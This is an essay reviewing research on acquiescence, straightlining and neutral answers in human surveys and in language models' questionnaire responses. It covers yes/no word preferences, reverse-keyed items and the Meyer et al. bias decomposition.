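Online surveys have no interviewer to please, and some find very little acquiescence. Zena (2021) gave a personality test to 703 American adults. Once Zena allowed for how flattering each statement was, the remaining tendency to agree was 3.3% of the length of the scale. On 15 pairs of opposites, such as "I tell a lot of lies" and "I tell the truth", the average answer was 0.03 on a scale from −3 to 3. (The averages published for the two halves of this set don't combine to 0.03, so one of them is probably a misprint.) Starting the scale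 with "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree" made no significant difference. Zena took this as a sign that people weren't satisficing, but it doesn't show that, because someone who agrees because they stopped before thinking of objections will agree wherever "agree" appears on the page.

Other online surveys find a great deal of acquiescence. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked people in the United States and China about political facts and conspiracy theories, using two versions of each question, worded so that agreeing with one meant the opposite of agreeing with the other. They found that acquiescence inflated estimates of how many people held conspiratorial or mistaken beliefs by up to 50%.

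The quality of the sample may explain much of this disagreement. Ornstein, in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, reanalyzed an experiment of this kind and found that people with postgraduate degrees seemed to acquiesce the most, the reverse of what satisficing theory predicts. A replication on the same survey platform gave nearly the same result, but on a better panel acquiescence was about a third as large. Presumably some respondents on the first platform clicked through without reading and answered the education question just as carelessly.

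### Agreeing is not the same as saying "yes"

Survey researchers seldom need to distinguish a person's tendency to agree from a liking for the word "agree". With a language model the distinction matters, because "yes" and "no" are tokens, and a model can favor a token for reasons unrelated to its meaning, as small base models do with "A" and "I". Suppose the statement is that a clause in a contract is valid:

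| Question | Pull toward the word "no" | Pull toward rejecting the statement | Pull toward accepting the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that the clause is valid? | "No" | "No" | "Yes" |
| Do you disagree that the clause is valid? | "No" | "Yes" | "No" |

With only the first question, a model that likes the word "no" looks exactly like one that tends to disagree.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, on 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish. Each item had a neutral form ("What kind of clause is this?", with "Valid" and "Void" as the answers), a plain yes-or-no form, and forms beginning "Do you agree", "Don't you agree" and "Do you disagree". The items were classification tasks on legal texts, with correct answers, rather than attitude questions. People acquiesce on factual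 questions too, so the results are relevant, but they don't show how a model answers when there is no correct answer.

Braun found no acquiescence. In English, all five models answered "yes" to "Do you agree?" less often than they chose the corresponding option in the neutral form. Braun reported that four of the five answered "no" more often under the "disagree" wording, where "no" implies agreement. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no" whatever it means. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

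The conclusion about the word "no" seems to rest on the wrong baseline. On the neutral English questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option (the one the later questions suggest) 2,915 times and the second 479 times. Under the "disagree" wording, it said "no" 1,390 times. Braun compares this with 479 and gets an increase of 190%. But "no" now stands for the first option, so a model that kept to its neutral answers would have said "no" 2,915 times. Llama said it less than half that often, and all five models said "no" less often than their neutral answers would imply.

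Braun published the full counts, which allows a check that doesn't involve the neutral questions. For each item, a consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its "yes" answers to the two questions should add up to 100% of the items. A higher total means that it answered "yes" to both more often than "no" to both.

| Model | English | German | Polish |
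|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 126% | 96% | 127% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 120% | 85% | 117% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 128% | 116% | 107% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 130% | 134% | 162% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 100% | 132% |

In English, four of the five models leaned toward "yes", and in Polish all five did. Among people, the percentages agreeing with a statement and with its reversal add up to about 112%, because 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. So by a measure close to the one used for people, most of these models acquiesced.

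The extra "yes" answers are still not good evidence of a tendency to agree. They could be an order effect, since the instructions listed "Yes" before "No". They could also come from a preference for the word "yes", or from going along with whichever attitude the question suggested, including disagreement. Parikh (2026) makes a related criticism in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, arguing that Braun's design can't separate a preference for a word from agreement because the questions always suggested the same one of the two options.

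The neutral questions are also inconclusive, because changing the format can itself shift answers. In a human study described in University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales*, Olson and colleagues compared an agree–disagree scale with one running from "Completely" to "Not at all". Scores differed, but the researchers attributed the difference to the second scale having only one negative option, not to reduced acquiescence.

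### Which word models prefer

Studies of moral questions more often find a lean toward "no". In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked both about doing something and about not doing it. They found the lean in models but not in people, and suggested that training models as chatbots may cause it. 404 Media reported that the difference between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in four models.

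In a larger study, *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) found the same lean in newer models. They gave eight models up to 105 short moral stories in six languages and asked, for example, both whether a character's action was wrong and whether it was right. The models leaned toward "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. Their average score was −0.11, where 0 is no bias, meaning the "yes" answers to the two questions added up to about 78% instead of 100%.

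Some of these answers may be sincere, since a respondent with no view on an act can truthfully deny both supporting and opposing it, and an act can be neither right nor particularly wrong. Parikh's results suggest that models do something similar. Parikh asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as whether Luna is the better name for a cat. When the prompt named only one option, the models said "yes" to 48% of the questions on average. When it also named the alternative, such as Willow, this fell to 31%, because models more often said "no" about both options. Parikh interprets the two "no" answers as declining to rank two matters of taste.

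Questions with correct answers avoid that difficulty. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on simple inferences, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Each model's score was its accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "yes" minus its accuracy on those whose correct answer was "no", so a model that always says "yes" scores +1 and one that always says "no" scores −1. Fifteen models leaned toward "yes" and fourteen toward "no", with scores from +0.84 to −0.66. The direction varied even within the Qwen3 family, which scored +0.53 with 1.7 billion parameters, −0.57 with 4 billion and +0.28 with 8 billion.

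Language models have no general bias toward "yes" or toward "no." A researcher who compares two models on yes-or-no value questions all worded in the same direction may mostly be measuring how each model tends to answer regardless of content.

### Taking "yes" and "no" away

Researchers can test whether a model tends to agree by replacing the answer words with neutral labels. Huang (2026) did this in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using ten models and a set of established moral dilemmas. Huang separately varied whether the question was about approving or opposing a course of action, which letter stood for the affirmative answer, and which answer came first. Once these are balanced, a pull toward the affirmative answer itself remains, which is the closest thing to acquiescence in any of these experiments.

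Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had an apparent bias toward "no" of −0.91, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible pull. Nearly all of it came from a pull toward the word "no" (−0.70) and toward the second position (−0.21). Its pull toward the affirmative answer was +0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased in the yes-or-no format, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a pull of +0.42 toward the affirmative answer. Presumably a pull toward the word "no" had been cancelling this out. The affirmative pull fell to +0.22 when Luna could reason more, as one would expect if it came from incomplete reasoning.

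The multilingual study found a milder version of the same contrast. Huang and colleagues sometimes had the models choose a letter that stood for a whole sentence, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" or "I support what Elsa did". In this format, the models leaned toward the sentence containing the word from the question. The lean averaged +0.08 and was positive in all 48 combinations, all of which had leaned toward "no" in the yes-or-no format. This could be acquiescence or just a tendency to repeat a word from the prompt.

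There is less evidence from ordinary survey statements. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that imitate human respondents, the typical text-generating model agreed slightly more than people did, by 0.21 of a human standard deviation. The audit measures how well models imitate people who themselves acquiesce, so it is weak evidence of how a model answers for itself.

### The dispute over "Wouldn't you agree?"

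Tjuatja and colleagues tested attitude questions directly by turning 176 two-option questions from their Pew set into yes-or-no questions that suggested the first option. For example, a question about whether the country was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?" Six of the nine models chose the suggested answer significantly more often, by 1.9 to 18.5 points. Llama 2 13B chose it less often, by 11.9 points, and the other two models showed no significant change. At first sight, this is the best evidence that models acquiesce on attitude questions.

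Braun objects that negative questions are ambiguous, because "yes" to "Don't you agree?" may not mean that the respondent agrees. Evidence from Huang and colleagues supports this objection for some wordings. They had models begin a sentence with "yes" or "no" and then checked whether the rest of the sentence matched. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. In English, nearly all of the problem came from questions like "Do you not agree?" or "Do you not oppose?", where "yes" affirmed the verb in only 22% of usable replies, compared with 99% after "Don't you think?" Tjuatja's questions are mostly of the "Don't you think?" kind, so ambiguity is probably a minor problem for them, unless the older models in that study handled such questions quite differently.

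A more serious problem is that "Wouldn't you agree?" is a leading question, whereas acquiescence means agreeing with a statement that someone merely puts forward. In Braun's own counts for English, all five models said "yes" more often to "Don't you agree?" than to "Do you agree?", by 4 to 8 points, which is as large as several of the shifts in Tjuatja's experiment. The effect can be much larger. When Hasan and colleagues changed "incorrect" and "invalid" in their questions to "not correct" and "not valid", which doesn't affect the logic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from answering "yes" 23.5% of the time to 84.5%, apparently because it treated "Is it not correct that...?" as a request for confirmation.

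Leading phrases don't always increase agreement. Parikh compared "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" and found that the second version lowered agreement by 7.1 points on average. Of the 106 models, 35 agreed significantly less and only 8 significantly more. Ending with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement by 27.3 points. A result from one leading phrase therefore doesn't establish acquiescence or rule it out.

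In Tjuatja's experiment, no question was reworded to suggest its second option. A better version would use the questions "Do you agree that the country is more united?" and "Do you agree that the country is more divided?" in separate conversations, give the answers neutral labels, and present them in both orders.

Satisficing theory predicted that models would agree with both a statement and its opposite, especially when they had done too little work to find objections. Some models do show this tendency when letters replace "yes" and "no", and Luna's improvement with more reasoning is the most encouraging result for the theory. But the tendency is close to zero in Sonnet 4.5 and large in the newer Sonnet 5, so it isn't a general feature of models and doesn't fade as they become more capable. In the yes-or-no format that most questionnaires use, preferences for particular words are often stronger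 than any tendency to agree and can work against it. The theory doesn't explain why one size of Qwen3 prefers "yes" and the next size prefers "no".

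## Reversed items and identical answers across a questionnaire

A full questionnaire shows whether someone is answering by content better than a single pair of opposite questions, which gives only a rough idea, because it has many statements about the same trait, some worded in each direction. Psychologists call an item forward-keyed if agreeing indicates more of the trait, and reverse-keyed if agreeing indicates less. In a test of neuroticism, the tendency to worry and become upset, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging the answers, researchers recode the reverse-keyed ones, so that a 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes a 4.

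### Flat answers and contradictory answers

Nondifferentiation, also called straightlining, is giving the same or nearly the same rating to every item in a set. Krosnick and Alwin found this pattern when people rated the qualities of a child. According to satisficing theory, the respondent picks a rating that seems reasonable for the first item and repeats it, which saves the work of judging each item separately.

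Survey researchers detect this by counting a person's longest run of identical answers, or by calculating the standard deviation of the person's answers, which is zero for someone who never varies. Like Krosnick and Alwin's measure, both methods can flag people who answered honestly.

Identical answers across a questionnaire can be truthful, so treating them as satisficing can be badly wrong. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, used data from 6,245 South Korean adults who said whether they could do each of seven things on a computer without help. Overall, 14.2% answered "not at all" to all seven, but among people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education, 86.3% did. Most of that group presumably could not use a computer and were answering truthfully.

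Song and Hong also had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, answer as 1,300 invented adults with matching demographics. None of them gave the lowest answer to every question, though 11.2% gave the highest answer throughout, close to the 10.7% of real people who did. In this case, the lack of uniformly lowest answers was a sign that something was wrong with the model's data.

Contradictory answers are better evidence of carelessness. It is hard to sincerely agree strongly with both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Clinical psychologists build such checks into their tests. The MMPI-3, a widely used personality test, has scales that detect inconsistent or fixed answering. Clinicians look at these scales first, and don't interpret the rest of the profile if the answers fail.

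Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, adapted this screening to language models, applying it to their confidence rather than their attitudes. After answering each question, each of 20 models chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Four models failed the screen. One of them, a Qwen model, kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, so its choices barely indicated whether it was right. But the screen passed a simulated respondent that kept 80% of its answers at random, even though its choices were unrelated to whether it was right. Checks like these catch extreme cases, but researchers have to measure a moderate bias to find out how much it distorts a score.

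### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, start from a simple model of an answer:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, $m$ is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1-to-5 scale), and $\theta_i$ is the respondent's position on the trait. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait shifts answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. The response bias $b_i$ shifts all answers in the same direction, up if positive and down if negative. The noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the answer to a particular item.

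Now average the answers to the forward-keyed items and, separately, the answers to the reverse-keyed items before recoding. With enough items the noise roughly cancels out, which leaves

$$\bar R_f = \theta + b, \qquad \bar R_r = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting the second average from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Solving for each gives

$$\hat\theta = m + \frac{\bar R_f - \bar R_r}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{\bar R_f + \bar R_r}{2} - m$$

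Suppose a model's answers average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones. Half the difference is 0.3, so the trait estimate is 3.3, slightly above the midpoint of 3. Half the sum is 3.9, so the bias estimate is 0.9 toward agreement. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report 4.2 and call the model high on the trait. With only the reverse-keyed items, the recoded score would be 6 − 3.6 = 2.4, and the same model would look low.

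More generally, if a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is $\theta + (1-2p)\,b$, so the bias cancels completely only when half the items are reversed. With a quarter reversed, this model would score 3.75, which still includes half the bias.

The formulas give sensible results for some respondents and misleading ones for others:

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
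|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and high on the trait | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| The model in the example | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Answers 3 to everything | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Anyone who gives the same answer to every item gets a trait estimate at the midpoint, whatever that answer is. Someone who always answers 3 also gets a bias estimate of zero, and so looks like a careful respondent with moderate views. Reversed items can't expose this straightlining, because "neither agree nor disagree" is a consistent answer to a statement and its opposite.

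The formulas also assume that the bias adds a fixed amount to every answer. As with option order, a different account can fit the same data. Suppose the model in the example ignores the content of 60% of the items and answers those with a mix of 4s and 5s that averages 4.5. It answers the other 40% by content, with a trait of 3.75. Its forward mean is then 0.4 × 3.75 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 4.2, and its reverse mean is 0.4 × 2.25 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 3.6, as before. If this account is right, the fixed-bias estimate of 3.3 is too close to the midpoint. A high score on a balanced questionnaire is therefore more informative than a middling one.

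Researchers had compared language models' answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before Meyer and colleagues set out this model. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item personality test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They measured "agree bias", the average score on forward-keyed items minus the average recoded score on reverse-keyed ones. In the example, agree bias is 4.2 − 2.4 = 1.8. It is always twice the bias estimate above.

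People's agree bias averaged close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, and GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's were both about 1.5, which means those two models' answers were about three-quarters of a point too high on a five-point scale. Both were clearly outside the usual human range. GPT-4 had more agree bias than 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. Three models are too few to show whether others also lean toward agreement.

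### Fifty-six models take a personality test

Meyer and colleagues gave a much longer test to 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. The test has 300 items and measures five broad traits. For each trait, 40% to 60% of the items are reverse-keyed. The researchers presented each item in a fresh conversation, at temperature 0, and told the model to give only one of the listed answers. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people.

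For each trait, they correlated respondents' mean answers to the forward-keyed items with their mean answers to the reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with the forward-keyed items agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. It is positive if respondents differ mainly in bias, because those who agree more with one kind of item also agree more with the other.

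| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | Leaving out five models that never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The correlation also shows how much of the variation comes from bias. If trait and bias are independent, with variances $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$, the two means have a covariance of $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, and each has a variance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$ once the noise has averaged out. Dividing gives the correlation $\rho$, and rearranging gives the bias share:

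$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

For neuroticism, bias accounted for (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% of the differences between models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% of the differences between people. Across the five traits, the shares were 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. Any remaining noise pulls both figures toward 50%, so the true gap is, if anything, larger.

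Five models each gave the same number for all 300 items. Four were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, but the fifth, TildeOpen, has 30 billion. Leaving these five out lowers the bias share only to about 78–87%, so they don't explain the main result.

These five models are the clearest case of straightlining in the studies here, but satisficing theory's explanation doesn't fit them. A person straightlines by carrying an answer over from one item to the next. These models received each item in a separate conversation, so they had no earlier answer to repeat. Their default answer was so strong that no statement in the test changed it.

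The direction of the bias doesn't fit the theory's prediction of agreement either. Some models leaned toward the high end of the scale and others toward the low end, much as the Qwen3 models differed over "yes" and "no". Meyer and colleagues' bias term also covers more than acquiescence. It could reflect a tendency to agree, a preference for large numbers, or a preference for one end of the list, and reversed items alone can't separate them.

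Some identical answers to reversed items may be sincere. Many items presuppose a body or a social life, such as "I like to go to parties". A model could truthfully deny both liking parties and avoiding them, since it never goes to any. The formulas would count this as a negative bias, but it is the same kind of double denial that Parikh found when asking models about names for a cat.

### Consistent answers without a trait

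Researchers often defend a questionnaire by showing that its items hang together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of items $n$ and the average correlation $\bar r$ between them, after recoding:

$$\alpha = \frac{n\,\bar r}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar r}$$

A high alpha can come from a shared response bias as well as from a single trait, because both make items correlate. Ten items with an average correlation of 0.61, for example, have an alpha of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent and take as a sign that the items measure a single trait.

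After recoding, a forward-keyed answer contains $\theta + b$ and a reverse-keyed answer contains $\theta - b$. Across respondents, two items with the same keying therefore have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two with opposite keying have $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. In a long questionnaire with a share $p$ of reversed items, the average over all pairs is

$$\sigma_\theta^2 + (1-2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

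Bias adds as much to the apparent consistency as the trait does when no items are reversed, but it adds nothing when half of them are. If models differed only in bias, their answers would look highly consistent on a questionnaire with no reversed items, but the average covariance between items would be about zero on one with half its items reversed.

Meyer and colleagues compared 29 instruments: one for each of the five personality traits and 24 for willingness to take risks. Some of the risk measures were questionnaires, and others were tasks such as choosing between two lotteries. In the lottery task, an item is forward-keyed if the risky option is B and reverse-keyed if it is A, so a model that always chooses B shows a bias toward B rather than a taste for risk.

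The larger an instrument's share of reversed items, the lower the average correlation between items in the models' answers (r = −0.95). Instruments with few or no reversed items had an average correlation of 0.61 and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments the average fell to about zero, and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −0.52 on one task. Negative values are possible because a short balanced set has more opposite pairs than matching ones. For example, two items of each kind make four opposite pairs and two matching ones.

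People showed the same pattern, but more weakly (r = −0.41). Their answers were less consistent than the models' on all-forward instruments and more consistent on balanced ones, as one would expect if people differ mostly in the trait. Some of the decline in people's consistency may come from the wording, since reversed items can be harder to understand or measure something slightly different.

The pattern also held when the researchers changed how they asked the questions. They varied whether the model could see the earlier items, whether they took its answer from its text or its probabilities, and whether the scale ran in its usual order or backward. In other conditions, they put a real person's earlier answers in the prompt and read the model's probabilities for the next one. The correlation was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions. The commercial models were tested only in the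 standard condition, so the evidence that the pattern holds across conditions comes from open models.

Many reversed items contain the word "not", and models' poor handling of negation may explain some individual answers, but it doesn't explain the overall result. Meyer and colleagues repeated the personality analysis without the reversed items that contained a negation, and the correlations between forward and reverse means changed by at most 0.08. One of the risk-related questionnaires, about impulsiveness, has an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items.

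High consistency can also mislead in studies where models imitate people. The answers from Song and Hong's invented adults had an alpha of about 0.94, yet the model chose the lowest category in only 0.18% of its answers about computers, compared with 21.5% for people. All the items asked whether the respondent could do something, so there were no reversed items to show whether the invented adults differed in skill or just in how readily they chose high answers.

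### What the bias share does not measure

The figure of 81–90% is bias's share of the differences between models, not of any one model's answer. Suppose every model had an agreeableness of 4.5, and their biases ranged from −0.3 to +0.3. Bias would account for 100% of the differences, yet every model would be clearly agreeable. Companies train their assistants toward similar behavior, so small trait differences between models would not be surprising.

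Meyer and colleagues' other results partly answer this. The models' trait estimates clustered near the midpoint on all five traits, which one would not expect from uniformly agreeable assistants. But a model that always gives the same answer, or answers many items without regard to their content, automatically gets a midpoint estimate. An estimate near 3 therefore shows that a model's answers express little of the trait, but not that the model would show none in another setting.

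They also scored each model twice on the instruments that had enough items of both kinds, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. The two profiles differed more for every model than for the average person. The average size of the bias was 0.09 for people and ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for models, with a mean of 0.23 for commercial models and 0.48 for open ones. (The paper doesn't make the unit clear, so the comparison is more useful than the figures themselves.)

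This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the "average person" is an average over many people. Some lean toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so much of their bias cancels out. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the typical commercial model was about as biased as the typical individual.

The study is also limited to personality and willingness to take risks, with no questionnaire on values or political attitudes. The bias was larger for the risk instruments (0.51 on average) than for the personality test (0.30). The researchers suggest that models may have seen more personality tests in training. If so, results for a well-known values questionnaire could differ from results for an obscure one. A model's bias was fairly stable within one family of questionnaires, but less so between questionnaires and tasks. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's bias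 on a personality test and subtract it from the model's answers about values.

In one of the lottery tasks, the position of the risky option depended on whether the lotteries involved gains or losses. Someone can reasonably take risks to avoid a loss and play safe with a gain, but in this task that would look like a response bias. This problem affects only one of the 29 instruments.

### Models imitating employees

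Two audits from 2026 compared language models with people on work questionnaires. The earlier one, *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, including age, education and job, and asked them to answer 68 items as those employees would. Thirteen of the items were reverse-keyed. The human answers came from 263 people. Although the models were playing a part, the results show how they handle a questionnaire.

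The simulated employees' answers varied less across the items than real employees' answers did, with a standard deviation within each respondent of 0.79 points, against 1.19 for people. The models avoided the ends of the scale and used the midpoint more. This is a mild form of nondifferentiation centered on the midpoint, the one answer that a respondent can give to two opposite items without contradiction.

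Their forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers, however, correlated negatively in all 31 models checked, as they do in people. Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations, but they gave every model the same neutral instruction and compared one model with another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave each model many profiles, and a profile can change the attitude that the model expresses. Most of the imitated employees' answers also came from a single request containing all 68 items, so the model could keep them consistent with one another. Assigning profiles helped older models much less. When Sühr and colleagues did this in 2023, only GPT-4 separated the two kinds of item, and only to a limited extent.

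The first version of the Lithuanian audit also reported strong acquiescence, with gpt-5.4-mini scoring 1.29 human standard deviations above people. This was a mistake, which the researchers corrected in their second audit, *Probable but Not Valid*.

Their original index was the forward mean minus the reverse mean. In the notation of Meyer and colleagues, this is

$$\bar R_f - \bar R_r = 2(\theta - m)$$

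The bias cancels out of the index, so the index can't measure acquiescence. Someone who answers 4 to everything scores 0, while the consistent respondent in the earlier table scores 3. The index rises when answers follow the content of the items, which is close to the opposite of what its name suggests.

A second error made this look like a difference between models and people. The file of human answers stored the reversed items in recoded form, while the model answers were in their original form. For the item "I usually resist new ideas", people's average answer was 1.86, which the file stored as 4.14. The average for gpt-5.4-mini was 1.97. The model had disagreed with the statement almost as much as people did, but the comparison put them more than two points apart. In effect, the index counted the model's correct handling of reversed items as acquiescence.

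The corrected index is the average of the two means minus the midpoint, so it matches Meyer and colleagues' bias estimate apart from the units. On this index, gpt-5.4-mini is only 0.21 standard deviations above people. Across the 37 models in the first audit, the corrected shift averages 0.24 and ranges from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Correcting the recoding error also moved gpt-5.4-mini from first place to tenth in the overall ranking.

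Even on a correct index, a high score may not reflect a general tendency to agree. The second audit also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of writing text. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, scored 2.68 standard deviations above people on the corrected index, entirely because of the reversed items. Its agreement was 6.2 standard deviations above people's on those items, but 0.85 below on forward-keyed items. Its average answer to "I usually resist new ideas" was 3.86, about two points above the human average.

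This model seems to respond to many reversed statements as if they pointed the other way. It doesn't have a general tendency to agree. The bias formula can't distinguish these two patterns, because it assumes a bias affects reversed and non-reversed items equally. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė could distinguish them only because they had human averages for each kind of item. Leaving out negated items, as Meyer and colleagues did, would not have been enough, since "I usually resist new ideas" is reversed but contains no "not".

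## Middle options, "don't know" and refusals

A respondent who always picks the middle of the scale looks consistent on reversed items, so researchers need another way to interpret middle answers. These answers are as ambiguous as "don't know". Some people choose "neither agree nor disagree" because they hold moderate views, and others because they have no opinion or don't want to work one out.

### An easy way out or an honest answer

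Suppose a survey asks whether the US military should be larger, smaller or "kept about as is". A careful respondent has to recall what they know about threats and budgets and weigh it. Choosing "kept about as is" requires none of this, and the answer is easy to defend because leaving things alone rarely sounds foolish. "Don't know" takes even less effort, because the respondent doesn't have to work out what the question means. This is why Krosnick listed both "don't know" and endorsing the status quo as symptoms of strong satisficing.

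The human evidence on middle options is less consistent. O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic (1999) found that answers could be more reliable when the scale had a middle option. That makes sense if some people hold middle positions, because without a midpoint they have to pick a side and may pick the other the next time they are asked.

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked people who had answered "neither" whether they held a view in the middle or had no opinion. Most had no opinion and had apparently chosen the middle to avoid admitting it. This seems to support satisficing theory only in part, because people who were more interested in the topic were more likely to answer this way, while the theory predicts that people who don't care are more likely to choose an easy answer.

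One view of "no opinion" options is that they screen out people who would otherwise make something up. The opposing view is that they invite people who do have an opinion to skip the work of reporting it. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) compared the two views in nine experiments. As satisficing theory predicts, people chose "no opinion" more often when they had less education and when the question came later in the survey. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, which suggests that it did not force many people to invent opinions.

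But "don't know" can also be the careful answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult factual questions that they could decline to answer. Among people with access to AI advice, rewarding accuracy and penalizing mistakes led them to decline more often. If declining were only a symptom of low effort, it shouldn't have become more common when people had more reason to try. Attitude questions have no correct answers to reward, so the result applies to them only loosely.

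People also differ in how much they think they need to know before answering. According to The Argument's *What women "don't know"*, women choose "don't know" more often than men, and research suggests that they hold themselves to a higher standard. In one study it describes, the gender gap in measured political knowledge was smaller when people answered in their own words than when they chose from a list.

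Survey organizations sometimes combine "don't know" answers with refusals. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey about AI, "no answer" includes people who skipped the question online and people who refused or said they didn't know on the telephone. When a question offers "not sure" as an option, "no answer" covers only skips and refusals.

### What a model's "neutral" can mean

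Suppose that a model reads "Personal freedom matters more than equality" and answers "neither agree nor disagree". There are at least four possible explanations:

- Its developer trained it to stay neutral on contested questions.
- It is declining to answer, and "neither" is the closest thing to a refusal on the list.
- The considerations it has learned for each side come out about even.
- It tends to choose the middle option whatever the statement is.

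Only the last is much like strong satisficing, and the third is close to optimizing. All four produce the same answer, and asking the same question a hundred times would not separate them. Sturgis's follow-up question is a natural thing to try, but a model whose developer trained it to disclaim opinions will presumably disclaim them there too. It is more useful to change the question in ways that should affect some of the four and not others:

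| Source of the neutral answer | Add "I decline to answer" | Ask about something uncontested, such as cruelty to animals | Add a strong reason to favor freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained neutrality | Stays neutral | Takes a side | Stays neutral |
| Refusal | Declines | Takes a side | Stays neutral |
| Even balance | Stays neutral | Takes a side | Moves toward freedom |
| Default to the middle | Stays neutral | Stays neutral | Stays neutral |

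These are predictions, and real models may combine several of the four. The last column also needs a control, because models often go along with whatever the user argues. A model that changes its answer as much for a weak argument as for a strong one is probably being agreeable rather than responding to the strength of the argument.

### Adding and removing the options

Tjuatja and colleagues ran two experiments on 126 of their Pew questions, using five-point scales. In one, they added "don't know" to the scale. When that option is missing, people without an opinion tend to choose other options, often the middle one, which is called opinion floating. If models do this too, they should choose the middle option less often when "don't know" is available. In the other experiment, they compared scales with and without a middle option. They expected that removing the middle would move answers to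 the mild options on either side, such as "somewhat agree".

The table shows both effects, apparently in percentage points. The first row is for a respondent who chooses at random. Such a respondent would pick the middle option 20% of the time on a five-option scale and 16.7% of the time when "don't know" is added as a sixth option. They would pick one of the two mild options 40% of the time with a middle option present and 50% of the time without one.

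| Respondent | Loss from the middle when "don't know" appears | Gain for the mild options when the middle is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +3.3 | +10.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | +4.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
| Llama 2 13B, base | +4.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | +2.4 | +12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | −1.3 (not significant) | +20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | −0.2 (not significant) | +21.3 |
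| Llama 2 70B, chat | +1.6 | +26.5 |
| Solar (tuned Llama 2 70B) | +1.9 | +17.5 |
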